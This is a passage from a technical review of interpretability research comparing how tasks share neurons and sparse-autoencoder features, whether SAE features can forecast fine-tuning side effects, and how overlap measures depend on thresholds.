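Comparing clean and corrupted prompts removes much of the false overlap that comes from dense features and massive activations, as long as the two prompts have the same length and first token. But the comparison can't separate two uses of one neuron. In the colour example, removing green from task A's input changes both neurons, and so does removing blue from task B's input.

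Comparing directions instead of unit identities works better in that case. A researcher can average the difference in activations between clean and corrupted inputs for each task, then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages. This requires no SAE, so splitting, absorption and seeds don't affect it. However, an average can be ambiguous when a task uses several features. If a task uses green and blue equally, its average points in the direction (−1, 0), exactly opposite to red, even though the task doesn't involve red.

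Comparing directions can also reveal absorption, but only if the comparison accounts for activation. The cosine similarity between the "short" feature and the "starts with S" direction is 0.12, too low to pass any ordinary test for a match. But multiplying each feature's cosine similarity by its activation shows that the two features contribute about equally. This method requires finding the "starts with S" direction first, which takes labelled examples and a guess about what the tasks share.

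Grouping similar features addresses splitting, opposite pairs and some of the differences between seeds. The uppercase and lowercase "L" features can count as one unit, as can two features that represent opposite ends of the same quantity. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, span much the same subspace in every run even though the individual features differ. Each run probably divides a common region of activation space differently. In artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a two-dimensional subspace, the SAEs found the subspace but did not reliably recover the individual features.

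It is difficult to choose how large to make the groups. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's unstable features effectively span about 60% of the dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size must share at least 20% of the dimensions, so two unrelated tasks could have a large part of their subspaces in common. Smaller groups are more informative, but they require a similarity threshold, and the measured overlap will depend on that threshold.

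Ablation excludes units that are active without contributing to a task, but it still counts units that matter to each task for a different reason. In the colour example, removing neuron 2 harms both tasks that use green and tasks that use blue.

The replacement value also matters. Delisle and Tan repeated their ranking, replacing each nonzero activation with another nonzero value from the same feature. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features recurred in another run, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did. Realistic replacement values therefore do not always prevent the tiles from dominating the ranking.

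A more precise test would remove a direction instead of a whole unit, as Chanin and colleagues did with the "short" feature. If removing the direction that task A relies on also harms task B, the tasks probably share more than a neuron. The test is still imperfect, because removing one direction from the activations also removes part of any other direction that isn't perpendicular to it. And even if task B is unharmed, fine-tuning on one task could still affect the other, because the same neurons' weights serve both directions.

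## Can sparse-autoencoder features forecast what fine-tuning will change?

Before supervised fine-tuning begins, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to identify more than half of the 100 features that the training will change most. It is less clear that these features predict which other subjects the training will affect, because the main test used only a few subjects and one of them dominates the results.

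The main evidence comes from the SAE-based Transferability Score (STS), which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. STS uses worked examples in a prompt to predict the effects of fine-tuning.

### How the score works

Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of SAE feature $j$ when the base model processes a question $x$ from the training data. Let $h_j(C, x)$ be its activation when worked examples $C$, also from the training data, come before the question. The average squared change is

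$$d_j = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(h_j(C, x) - h_j(x))^2\big]$$

The method predicts the set of shifted features, $D_N$, by taking the $N$ features with the largest $d_j$. Zhang and colleagues set $N$ to 100.

There are two ways to score another subject $B$. One adds up the activations of the predicted features on questions from $B$:

$$\text{STS}_{act}(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in B} \sum_{j \in D_N} h_j(x)$$

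The other measures how far these features move when worked examples from $B$, written $C_B$, come before the question:

$$\text{STS}_{ICL}(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in B} \sum_{j \in D_N} \big(h_j(C_B, x) - h_j(x)\big)^2$$

In-context learning (ICL) is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. A higher score predicts a larger change in performance on $B$.

This can give a very different answer from plain overlap between two tasks. Here are invented activations for a dictionary of four features:

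| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths question | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Maths question after worked examples | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Law question | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Physics question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Maths shares both of its two most active features with law (a Jaccard index of 1) and neither with physics (a Jaccard index of 0). But the worked examples change only features 3 and 4. With $N = 2$, STS$_{act}$ is 0 for law and 5 for physics, so it predicts that training on maths will affect physics more.

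The score therefore leaves out general-purpose features that are equally active with and without the examples. It can include features that the task barely uses before training, which a list of active features would miss. It isn't symmetric, because the features come from the training task and only their activation is measured on the other subject. Unlike the Jaccard index or the cosine, it isn't corrected for the overall level of activity, so a subject that activates most features strongly will tend to have a high STS$_{act}$.

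The change in activations caused by worked examples may also provide some of the information that activation overlap lacks. It shows roughly how activations have to move to produce better answers, which is related to the error signal in the formula for a single training step. But squaring the change discards its direction, which would distinguish help from harm.

### Does prompting reveal the features that will move?

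In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with long worked solutions. They used an SAE with 28,672 features to analyse the residual stream at layer 25 of 28. The 100 features that fine-tuning moved most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most shifted features to zero quickly reduced accuracy on a separate maths test, but setting random features to zero did not. Fine-tuning therefore concentrated much of its effect in features that matter for maths, although three quarters of the change lay outside the top 100.

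Of the 100 features predicted from only two worked examples, 57 were among the 100 that fine-tuning moved most. The overlap was 62 for fine-tuning on code and 57 for fine-tuning on conversations about health.

Two random sets of 100 features from this dictionary would share 0.35 features on average. That baseline is too easy to beat, because many features never activate on mathematical text and so their activations can't change. But even if only 1,000 features activated on such text, two random sets of 100 from that group would share about 10.

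The forecast worked much less well on the raw dimensions of the residual stream, the numbers that the SAE takes as input. Fine-tuning spread its changes more evenly across these, leaving no small group to identify. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 raw dimensions, so chance alone would produce about 3 matches in 100. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAE features make the forecast possible because each tends to represent a single concept. Sparsity may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Most features are zero on most tokens, so the features that are active on mathematical text have the most opportunity to change, whether through a prompt or training.

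That suggests a simpler forecast, a list of the 100 features most active on the training data. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the shifted features this list would have contained. Without that comparison, we can't tell from this experiment whether the worked examples add anything to a measure of activity, or whether fine-tuning mainly changes the features a task already uses.

Another missing comparison is between tasks. The researchers predicted which features would shift for maths, code and health, and fine-tuned the model on each, but they report only how well each prediction matched its own training run. If the code prediction matched the maths run almost as well as the maths prediction did, the 57 matches would mostly be features that shift under any training. It would also be useful to know how many top-100 features two maths runs with different random seeds share, as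 an upper limit.

There is some evidence that the predicted features are specific to maths. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label features as maths, code or dialogue, based on the ten texts that activated each one most. It labelled 93 of the top 100 predicted features as maths. In a separate check, 63 of 100 maths features were among the top 500 predicted features, compared with 7 of 100 code features. However, the labels are crude because, with only three options, the model could easily label a feature as maths when it responds to any long, step-by-step solution.

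The researchers also tested whether the predicted features are useful for training. They froze the model and trained only small added layers, which took 3,000 predicted features at each of five layers as input. This raised accuracy on the maths test from 74.7% to 76.9%. The same training with random features lowered it to 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.3%, so training through the predicted features produced about a third of that improvement.

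### Is prompting a good stand-in for fine-tuning?

The forecast assumes that worked examples change a model's activations much as training on them would, but several direct comparisons have found large differences.

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) gave models with 1 to 4 billion parameters a few examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned the same models on the same examples. They compared the outputs of the attention blocks at the tokens where the model generates its answer. Prompting and fine-tuning produced quite different activations, especially in the middle layers.

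A second experiment by Mishra and colleagues supports this. They trained a model to reproduce the activations it has when it sees examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned it as usual. With four examples of film-review sentiment, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 90.4% accuracy this way, compared with 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.4% with the examples in the prompt. The gain from the extra step suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not change activations in the way prompting does.

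Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning also have their main effects at different depths. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and fine-tuned models until they were about as accurate as the original models with five examples in the prompt. They then grouped questions by the similarity of their activations. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B, the groups matched the exam's subjects closely when the prompt had five examples (adjusted Rand index of 0.82) and much less closely when it had none (below 0.27). Fine-tuning left the subjects more mixed there, but in the later layers it grouped the questions more clearly by the letter of the answer.

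These findings are compatible with the 57 matches, because Zhang and colleagues asked which features change most, and two methods can move the same features by different amounts or in opposite directions. They also measured the matches at layer 25, close to the output, where Mishra and colleagues found better agreement. The forecast could be less accurate in the middle of the model. Zhang and colleagues report that the final score still correlated with changes in performance when they used SAEs from layers 15 and 20, but they don't report how many features matched at those layers.

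Prompting may also fail to teach the task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares four examples in a prompt with a LoRA correction trained on 160 answers. The examples produced about half of LoRA's gain on character traits (0.30 against 0.57) and about two thirds on text transformations (0.60 against 0.94), but almost none on a group of tasks the paper calls maps (0.02 against 0.87). LoRA had far more data, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but the same imbalance exists when a forecast uses two examples to stand in for 817. If the examples don't help the model do the task, the features they affect are unlikely to be the ones that training needs to change.

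### When the forecast failed

The stand-in failed in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of training it to reproduce given ones. They made the forecast as before, using reference solutions as the worked examples. Far fewer of the predicted features matched the ones that changed, and the score had little correlation with changes in performance.

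When the researchers replaced the predicted features with the ones that had actually changed, the correlation became strong. The failure therefore lay in the choice of features, which suggests that the rest of the method works. But the corrected score can't forecast what fine-tuning will change, because finding the right features requires a model that has already been fine-tuned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score can still spare researchers from testing that model on every subject.

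They attribute the failure to reinforcement learning not giving the model answers to learn from. The model learns from its own attempts, which may differ greatly from the reference solutions. Using the base model's own correct answers as the worked examples could test this explanation.

### Does the score predict changes in performance?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each version of the score and the size of the change in performance. For comparison, the last column shows the correlation, calculated from the published changes, for a measure that gives engineering a high score and every other subject the same low one.

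| Model | STS$_{act}$ | STS$_{ICL}$ | Engineering against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The paper's abstract puts these correlations above 0.7, the version on the conference's website puts them above 0.75, and the main text puts them above 0.6. Only "above 0.6" holds for every result in the table, and "above 0.75" is true only of STS$_{ICL}$ on LIMO. In the one model tested with other training data, STS$_{ICL}$ had correlations of 0.77 for code and 0.71 for health conversations.

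A high correlation proves little here. Engineering changed far more than any other subject in all three models, falling by 9 to 12%, while the next largest change in Gemma was less than 4%. A measure that ranked engineering first would therefore have a high correlation even if it ordered the other subjects badly. The benchmark could not have been used as a forecast, since nobody knew beforehand that engineering would change most. But it does as well as STS$_{ICL}$ in Llama and better in Gemma, so there is little evidence that the score can rank the remaining subjects.

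The choice of subjects also raised the correlations. Of the 14 subjects, Zhang and colleagues selected four "with the largest and smallest performance shifts", which could mean four in total or four of each kind. Leaving out the middle of a range makes a relationship look stronger. Given the spread of Llama's results, a correlation of 0.6 over all 14 subjects would rise to about 0.68 with the eight most extreme, or 0.76 with four. If there were only four, a correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance about one time in five. The researchers repeated each experiment three times and the correlations varied by at most 0.03, but repeating an experiment doesn't make up for having few subjects.

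The selection also excluded maths. The predicted features are mostly maths features, so we would expect maths questions to engage them strongly and have a high score. But performance on MMLU-Pro maths changed by only 0.89% in Llama, 2.89% in Qwen and 1.41% in Gemma. These were among neither the largest nor the smallest changes in any model. Including maths could have lowered the correlations noticeably.

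The score also does not predict whether performance will rise or fall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they focused on the size of the change because nearly every subject got worse. The score can therefore be used to warn of damage after this kind of training. In Gemma, however, maths improved, and the score alone could not distinguish this gain from a loss of the same size. For training that helps some subjects and harms others, the score would identify which subjects to test, but not whether they had improved or worsened.

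Simpler measures did much worse, at least in Qwen. Their correlations with the changes were 0.03 for a predictor built from raw activations in the other subject, 0.08 for one built from SAE features, and 0.11 for the similarity between activations on the training data and on the other subject. Even comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, which requires the fine-tuned model, gave a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.79 for STS in the same comparison.

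These are the most direct results on whether activation overlap can predict side effects, and they are discouraging. General similarity between two bodies of text was almost useless for predicting which subjects would change. However, none of the baselines was a Jaccard index between sets of active features, and all the comparisons come from a single training run on the selected subjects.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the score to limit damage. They added 220 engineering and law questions to LIMO, with answers written by the original model. Extra engineering data improved performance on engineering considerably, while extra law data made little difference to law. Mixing the two in proportion to their scores gave balanced performance, with a slightly lower score on the maths test (80.1% instead of 81.3%). This is a sensible way to use a forecast, but they chose engineering and law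 because they already knew these had changed most and least. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the score would have identified the right subjects to protect.

### Does a base model's SAE still work after fine-tuning?

A forecast about features is useful only if the features keep their meaning during fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues assume they do. The most basic way to check this is to test whether an SAE trained on the base model can still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations.

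In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran this check on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on each base model, then applied them to the chat version, which its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The share of variance the SAEs failed to explain rose by 7 to 8%. Most of the increase came from switching the text from web pages to conversations, and only 2 to 3% came from switching the model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better.

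SAEs trained on a base model can fail on the fine-tuned model when fine-tuning changes the weights a lot. For example, SAEs for the first version of Gemma 2B don't work on its chat model, whose weights are unusually far from those of the base model. It is worth measuring the SAE's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned model before interpreting any change in features.

A dictionary can reconstruct two models' activations well even when different features are active in each. Galichin and colleagues gave base and chat models the same text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the sets of active features had a Jaccard index between 0.1 and 0.5, which means the models shared between 18 and 67 of the 100 features in each set. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning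 that the dictionary still describes the model but its features activate in different contexts or with different strengths.

### Feature drift and refusal

A case study by Galichin and colleagues shows why drift makes forecasting difficult. Chat models refuse harmful requests, and base models generally don't. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found the 64 features in each whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists.

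They then combined the features on each list into a single direction, choosing the combination that best matched a known "refusal direction" in the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Adding the first direction to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% of the time for the second.

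A list of the base model's most active features on harmful requests would therefore have included almost none of the features that the chat model uses to refuse. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes the features a task already engages. It is not conclusive, because the two models received different prompt formats and the researchers measured activations at the last token of each prompt. Some features may differ because of that token rather than because of refusal.

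Galichin and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and does not need to create new ones. But with an SAE trained on a base model, anything new can appear only as a mixture of old features or as reconstruction error. The direction built from 64 chat features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it captured only about a quarter of that direction's squared length. The rest could involve other old features, new ones, or both.

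Drift is also a problem for STS, which uses the base model to measure how strongly a subject engages the predicted features. If fine-tuning makes a feature respond to new kinds of text, the base model's activations can't show which subjects will engage it afterwards. Worked examples in the prompt might reveal some of these new responses, which could be one reason STS$_{ICL}$ did better than STS$_{act}$ in two of the three models.

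### Small changes in activations, large changes in features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that fine-tuning can change SAE features a great deal while the activations they are computed from appear almost unchanged. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: inference between sentences, school maths, responses to harmful requests, and calls to software tools. After training on sentence inference, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, while the similarity for their SAE features was 0.557. At layer 7, the similarity was 0.996 for activations and 0.874 for features.

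SAE features can change much more than the raw activations they are computed from. Suppose 95% of an activation vector's squared length lies along one direction that training leaves unchanged. If the vectors from before and after training have a cosine similarity of 0.96, their remaining parts have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. An SAE can represent that remainder with many separate features, so its feature activations can change a lot. Thresholds add to the effect because a small change in activation can switch a feature on or off. A high cosine similarity between raw activations is therefore poor evidence that training has preserved a task's features.

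Chopra also looked for features unrelated to the training task. He or she found the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, pushed the base model's activations along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. At layer 22, features related to computer code were the largest group for both school maths (25%) and sentence inference (40%), although neither task involves code.

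If this is right, even a perfect forecast of the features relevant to a task would miss many of the features that training disturbs. But these percentages represent 5 features out of 20 and 4 out of 10. Chopra doesn't compare them with the share of code features in the whole dictionary, or among the features that switch when activations move in a random direction. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether fine-tuning disturbs code features in particular or they are just common.

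The same method also casts doubt on Chopra's conclusion that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers most. This conclusion rests on 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, Chopra listed ten features for each direction that switched an unusually large number, so the totals show only that layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one. The similarity of the features themselves fell further at layer 22 (to 0.707) than at layer 7 (to 0.898), as in the other tasks.

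### Matching features between separate dictionaries

A fixed SAE can't reveal a feature that exists only after fine-tuning. The alternative is to train a new SAE on each model and look for matching features. Horn and Elliott (2025) did this with a one-layer transformer in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*. They trained the base model on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories. They counted a feature as persisting if its activations over 3 million tokens had a correlation above 0.8 with those of a feature in the new model's SAE.

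Only 959 features from the base model persisted in either fine-tuned model, about 6% of a dictionary with 16,384 entries. One of them, which responds to variable assignments in code, persisted even in the model fine-tuned on stories. Another feature, which responds to Python's error-handling syntax, had no good match after training on Lua. Its closest counterpart had a correlation of 41% and was much more active on other tokens.

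This figure probably understates how many features survive fine-tuning. Because SAEs trained from different seeds differ so much, many features would have seemed to disappear even if the model had not changed. Horn and Elliott also trained each SAE on a different mixture of text, which is another reason the SAEs' features would differ. To separate these causes, a study would need to train two SAEs on the unchanged base model and use their match rate as the baseline.

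The two approaches therefore have opposite biases. A fixed SAE makes fine-tuning look like a rearrangement of old features because it can represent only those, while separate SAEs make most features look new. The fixed SAE is more practical for forecasting, since an SAE can't be trained on the fine-tuned model before that model exists, but it limits the forecast to changes that the old features can describe.

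### Rival forecasts

No one seems to have independently replicated STS yet. Two other studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether measurements of the base model can predict side effects, and their results differ somewhat.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) proposes that a trained behaviour spreads to contexts that the base model represents similarly to the training context. In this account, fine-tuning moves the activations of similar queries in the same direction, so a query the developer never trained on can trigger the learned behaviour. The paper also proposes reducing this similarity during training to limit the spread.

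If similarity in the base model controls what spreads, it should be a useful forecast, but Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.11 between the similarity of subjects and changes in performance. Both findings could be correct, because similarity might predict where a behaviour will appear but not how much a skill will deteriorate. An inappropriate style of answer may spread to any query that looks like the training queries, while accuracy on engineering questions may depend on calculation steps that a general measure of similarity barely reflects. Testing both forecasts on the same fine-tuned models would show whether this explanation holds.

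*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies the effects of directly altering an SAE feature to steer a model, rather than the effects of fine-tuning. It uses statistics collected before the intervention to predict how stable the result will be and how far the effects will spread. These statistics were better predictors than a feature's frequency or activation strength in all four models tested, though the result was weak in Gemma 2 2B. The best predictors differed between models and dictionaries.

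Steering doesn't change the weights, so successful steering doesn't show that fine-tuning is predictable. But the variation between models is a reason for caution about STS, which had some of the same inconsistency. The simpler version of the score worked better than the other version in Qwen but worse in Llama and Gemma. A developer with a new model or SAE would probably have to run a few fine-tuning experiments first to find out which version to trust.

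## How far does the answer depend on where the threshold is set?

Some broad findings hold across a wide range of thresholds, such as that tasks overlap more within a domain than between domains. But the amount of overlap depends heavily on the threshold, and moving it can reverse which of two tasks looks more closely related to a third. Almost every method in this field has at least one threshold. STS, for example, keeps the 100 features that worked examples change most.

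### Four cut-offs

An overlap figure usually depends on several cut-offs, which researchers apply one after another:

1. The activity cut-off is the activation above which a unit counts as active on a token.
2. The selection cut-off is the number or share of top-scoring units that the researcher keeps.
3. The recurrence cut-off is the share of a task's examples in which a unit must make the selection.
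4. The sparsity of an SAE limits how many features can be active at once. Its developer sets this during training, before anyone compares tasks.

The same percentage threshold can keep very different numbers of neurons and SAE features. Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of units for each example in Gemma 2 2B. This left about 24,000 of the 239,616 neurons. For SAE features, they took 10% of only those with a nonzero score on the example, because most features are inactive on both the clean and the corrupted input. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features had a nonzero score, so about 1,100 to 3,100 were kept. The different starting numbers could account for much of the gap in size between the final feature sets and the larger neuron sets.

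The fourth cut-off affects this comparison too. For each layer, Li and Subramani chose the Gemma Scope SAE with closest to 100 active features per token. With a sparser SAE, they would have had fewer features to select from.

The recurrence cut-off also affects some units much more than others. When Li and Subramani required neurons to recur in 75% of examples instead of 50%, the neuron sets shrank by a factor of 5 to 10. The component sets selected with EAP-IG shrank by a factor of only about 3, even when a component had to recur in every example.

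### How a cut-off can reverse a ranking

Suppose three tasks rank their most important neurons as follows, with the most important first:

- Task A: 1, 2, 3, 4
- Task B: 1, 2, 9, 10
- Task C: 3, 4, 1, 2

The table shows the Jaccard index between task A and each of the others.

| Neurons kept | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 |

If we keep two neurons, B looks identical to A and C looks unrelated to it. If we keep four, C looks identical to A, and A and B share only a third of their combined neurons. Both results are correct because A and B have the same top two neurons, while A and C have the same top four in a different order. Which similarity matters depends on how much neurons 3 and 4 contribute to task A, which the rankings don't show.

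### Which findings survive?

Han and colleagues repeated their comparison of 46 tasks at four selection cut-offs. The last column shows the overlap expected for random sets of the same size.

| Neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

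At every cut-off, tasks from the same domain overlapped significantly more than tasks from different domains (p < 0.0001), but the ratio between the two overlaps fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Tasks from different domains overlapped more at the 5% cut-off than tasks from the same domain did at 1%, so comparing raw overlaps from studies with different cut-offs would be misleading.

Han and colleagues give two reasons for the falling ratio. Larger sets include more neurons that contribute weakly to many tasks, and the Jaccard index tends to rise as sets grow. The first seems more important, because between the 0.1% and 5% cut-offs, overlap between domains rose by 7.2 percentage points, while overlap between random sets rose by only about 2.5.

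The researchers also repeated their ablation experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points on tasks in other domains. Ablating 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The ratio between the two losses fell from 12.9 to 2.6, while the difference grew from 13.8 points to 26.4. The smaller set therefore looks more specific if we compare the losses by their ratio, but the larger set does if we compare them by their difference.

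Li and Subramani varied the selection cut-off from 1% to 30% and the recurrence cut-off from 50% to 100%. Average neuron overlap never exceeded 0.12. Neuron sets also remained specific to their tasks, although the specificity gap shrank as the sets grew, probably because removing a larger set harms every task. When the selection cut-off rose from 10% to 30%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 points with relevance patching.

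The results for components depend more on the threshold. With EAP-IG, average overlap stayed between 0.36 and 0.80 in every model when the selection cut-off was at least 5%. With relevance patching, it fell from about 0.38 to nearly zero as the recurrence cut-off rose from 50% to 100%. So unrelated tasks share many components at most EAP-IG settings, but with relevance patching they do so only when the recurrence cut-off is fairly loose.

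Very strict cut-offs cause other problems. Keeping 1% of components leaves about three per example in Gemma 2 2B, and the Jaccard index of two sets of three can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. In the instruction-tuned version, no component was selected often enough to represent the logic task or the story task. At the 1% cut-off, the components for addition were specific to addition in most models, which was not true of component sets in general at looser cut-offs.

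These sweeps measure averages over many pairs of tasks, and a stable average can hide reversals like the one in the example. A direct test would rank all the pairs by overlap at each cut-off, then compare the rankings. Han and colleagues already compare rankings this way between models and find an average Kendall's rank correlation of 0.70. The same calculation between cut-offs would show whether the closest pairs stay closest.

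### Scoring methods disagree as well

Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and relevance patching gave component scores with an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 on the same example. The two methods' final sets for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component sets for two different tasks overlapped much more, with a Jaccard index of 0.56.

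The two methods often select different types of component. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG selected about 24 MLP blocks and no attention heads, while relevance patching selected about 11 blocks and 7 heads. Even if EAP-IG had selected all 11 of those blocks, the index would be only 0.35. Changing the selection cut-off is unlikely to fix this, because the methods rank the components differently.

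The methods agree better about the general properties of the sets. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that results from the two methods, compared across tasks and kinds of unit, had a correlation of 0.87 for the specificity gap and 0.92 for the share of each example's selected units that belong to the task's set. Some of this agreement probably arises because both methods detect the large differences between components and smaller units. Still, a claim that neurons are more specific than components is safer than a claim about which neurons two tasks share.

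### Features just below the cut-off

The cut-off inside an SAE is easy to overlook because researchers usually see only the features that pass it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026; not the Li who co-wrote the study with Subramani) studies how much information lies below it. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ features with the highest encoder scores, a feature's margin is how far its score must move before the feature enters or leaves the selection.

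The lowest-scoring feature an SAE selects may score only slightly higher than the next one, so a small change in scores can change the selection. If $k = 2$ and three features score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the SAE selects the first two. If the second score falls to 2.9, the SAE selects the first and third instead, and the two selections have a Jaccard index of 1/3.

Li set single active features to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, trained on consecutive layers of Pythia models with at most 160 million parameters. This changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations, compared with 5% in a ReLU SAE. A ReLU feature that crosses its cut-off starts from zero, while a TopK feature jumps to about the value of the cut-off.

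Li also examined whether SAEs trained from different seeds give the same attribution graph. An attribution graph is a table of estimated effects between features in two layers. Each entry is the slope of a later feature's score with respect to an earlier feature's activation:

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions of the earlier features, $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's computation between the two layers, and the rows of $E$ are the encoder weights of the later features.

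To compare two seeds, A and B, Li did not look for one-to-one matches between features. Instead, Li approximated each feature's direction in A as a combination of a few directions in B, and did the same for the encoder weights:

$$D_A \approx D_B M, \qquad E_A \approx N E_B$$

Substituting these into the formula for A's graph gives $W_A \approx N W_B M$, so B's graph can be translated into A's features. The translation's score is 1 minus the ratio of its squared error to the squared size of A's graph. A perfect translation scores 1, and a table of zeros scores 0.

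Li trained six pairs of SAEs on Pythia-70M, with the two SAEs in each pair, A and B, trained from different seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 features and selected 32 per token. Li then used a translation from B's features to reconstruct A's graph for the features A had selected. The translation scored 0.85 when it could use all of B's features, but 0.47 when it could use only those B had selected.

To find the missing part, Li added back some of B's unselected features. Adding the 10% with scores closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss, while adding a random 10% recovered 11%. The two SAEs therefore contain much of the same information but divide it among features differently, and some of those features fall below the cut-off in one SAE. The 10% closest to the cut-off are just below it only in a loose sense, because there are about 1,600 of them, 50 times as many as B selected.

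The same problem could affect measures of overlap between tasks, although the study does not compare tasks. A feature could score almost the same on two tasks but count as used in only one, because one score is just above the cut-off and the other just below. Repeating the comparison with a new SAE could also change the result, because different features could fall just below the cut-off.

Features near the cut-off may affect the list of active features more than they affect the model's output. Li developed a graph that predicts the new scores after an intervention and then selects the top $k$ again. In one pair of SAEs, this cut the median relative error in predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li inserted the predicted activations into the model on a subject–verb agreement task, the new graph predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than the standard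 one. The features that entered the top $k$ accounted for only 8% of the change in output. An opposite change in the reconstruction error cancelled out much of the apparent change in the SAE features.

### Alternatives to a single cut-off

The simplest remedy is to report overlap across a full range of cut-offs and recalculate the chance level at each one. The table shows both for all pairs of tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, with approximate values calculated from Li and Subramani's average counts for EAP-IG.

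| Components kept per example | Average overlap | Random sets | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.02 | 21 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.37 |

Raw overlap is highest at the 30% cut-off, but so is the overlap expected by chance. The ratio of raw to chance overlap falls from 21 to 3, while the difference between them changes much less. Plotting overlap as a curve across cut-offs removes the need to pick one, but the researcher still has to choose how to correct for chance.

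Rank correlation uses the whole ranking, so it needs no cut-off. In the example with tasks A, B and C, suppose there are ten neurons and those not listed tie for last place. Spearman's correlation is 0.50 between A and B and 0.88 between A and C, which places A closer to C than to B, as the cut-off of four does. But rank correlation treats a difference between ranks 1 and 101 the same as one between ranks 200,001 and 200,101. Most neurons in a real model have scores near zero, and their order may be mostly noise.

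Weighted overlap keeps the size of each score. For scores $u_k$ and $v_k$ that are never negative,

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_k \min(u_k, v_k)}{\sum_k \max(u_k, v_k)}$$

Suppose each task's four neurons score 10, 9, 2 and 1, in order of importance. The weighted overlap is 0.76 between A and B and 0.16 between A and C. If the scores are instead 10, 9, 8 and 7, the overlap is 0.39 between A and B and 0.79 between A and C. By this measure, B is closer to A when neurons 3 and 4 contribute little to A, and C is closer when they contribute almost as much as neurons 1 and 2, a difference that the rankings don't show.

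If one task's scores are exactly twice another's, their weighted overlap is 0.5 even though the profiles have the same shape, so researchers should usually divide each profile by its total first. Weighted overlap also can't recover what an SAE has already discarded. In the example with three features, the weighted overlap between the profiles before and after the small change is 0.45 for the SAE's activations and 0.98 for the encoder's scores, so for TopK SAEs it makes sense to compare both.

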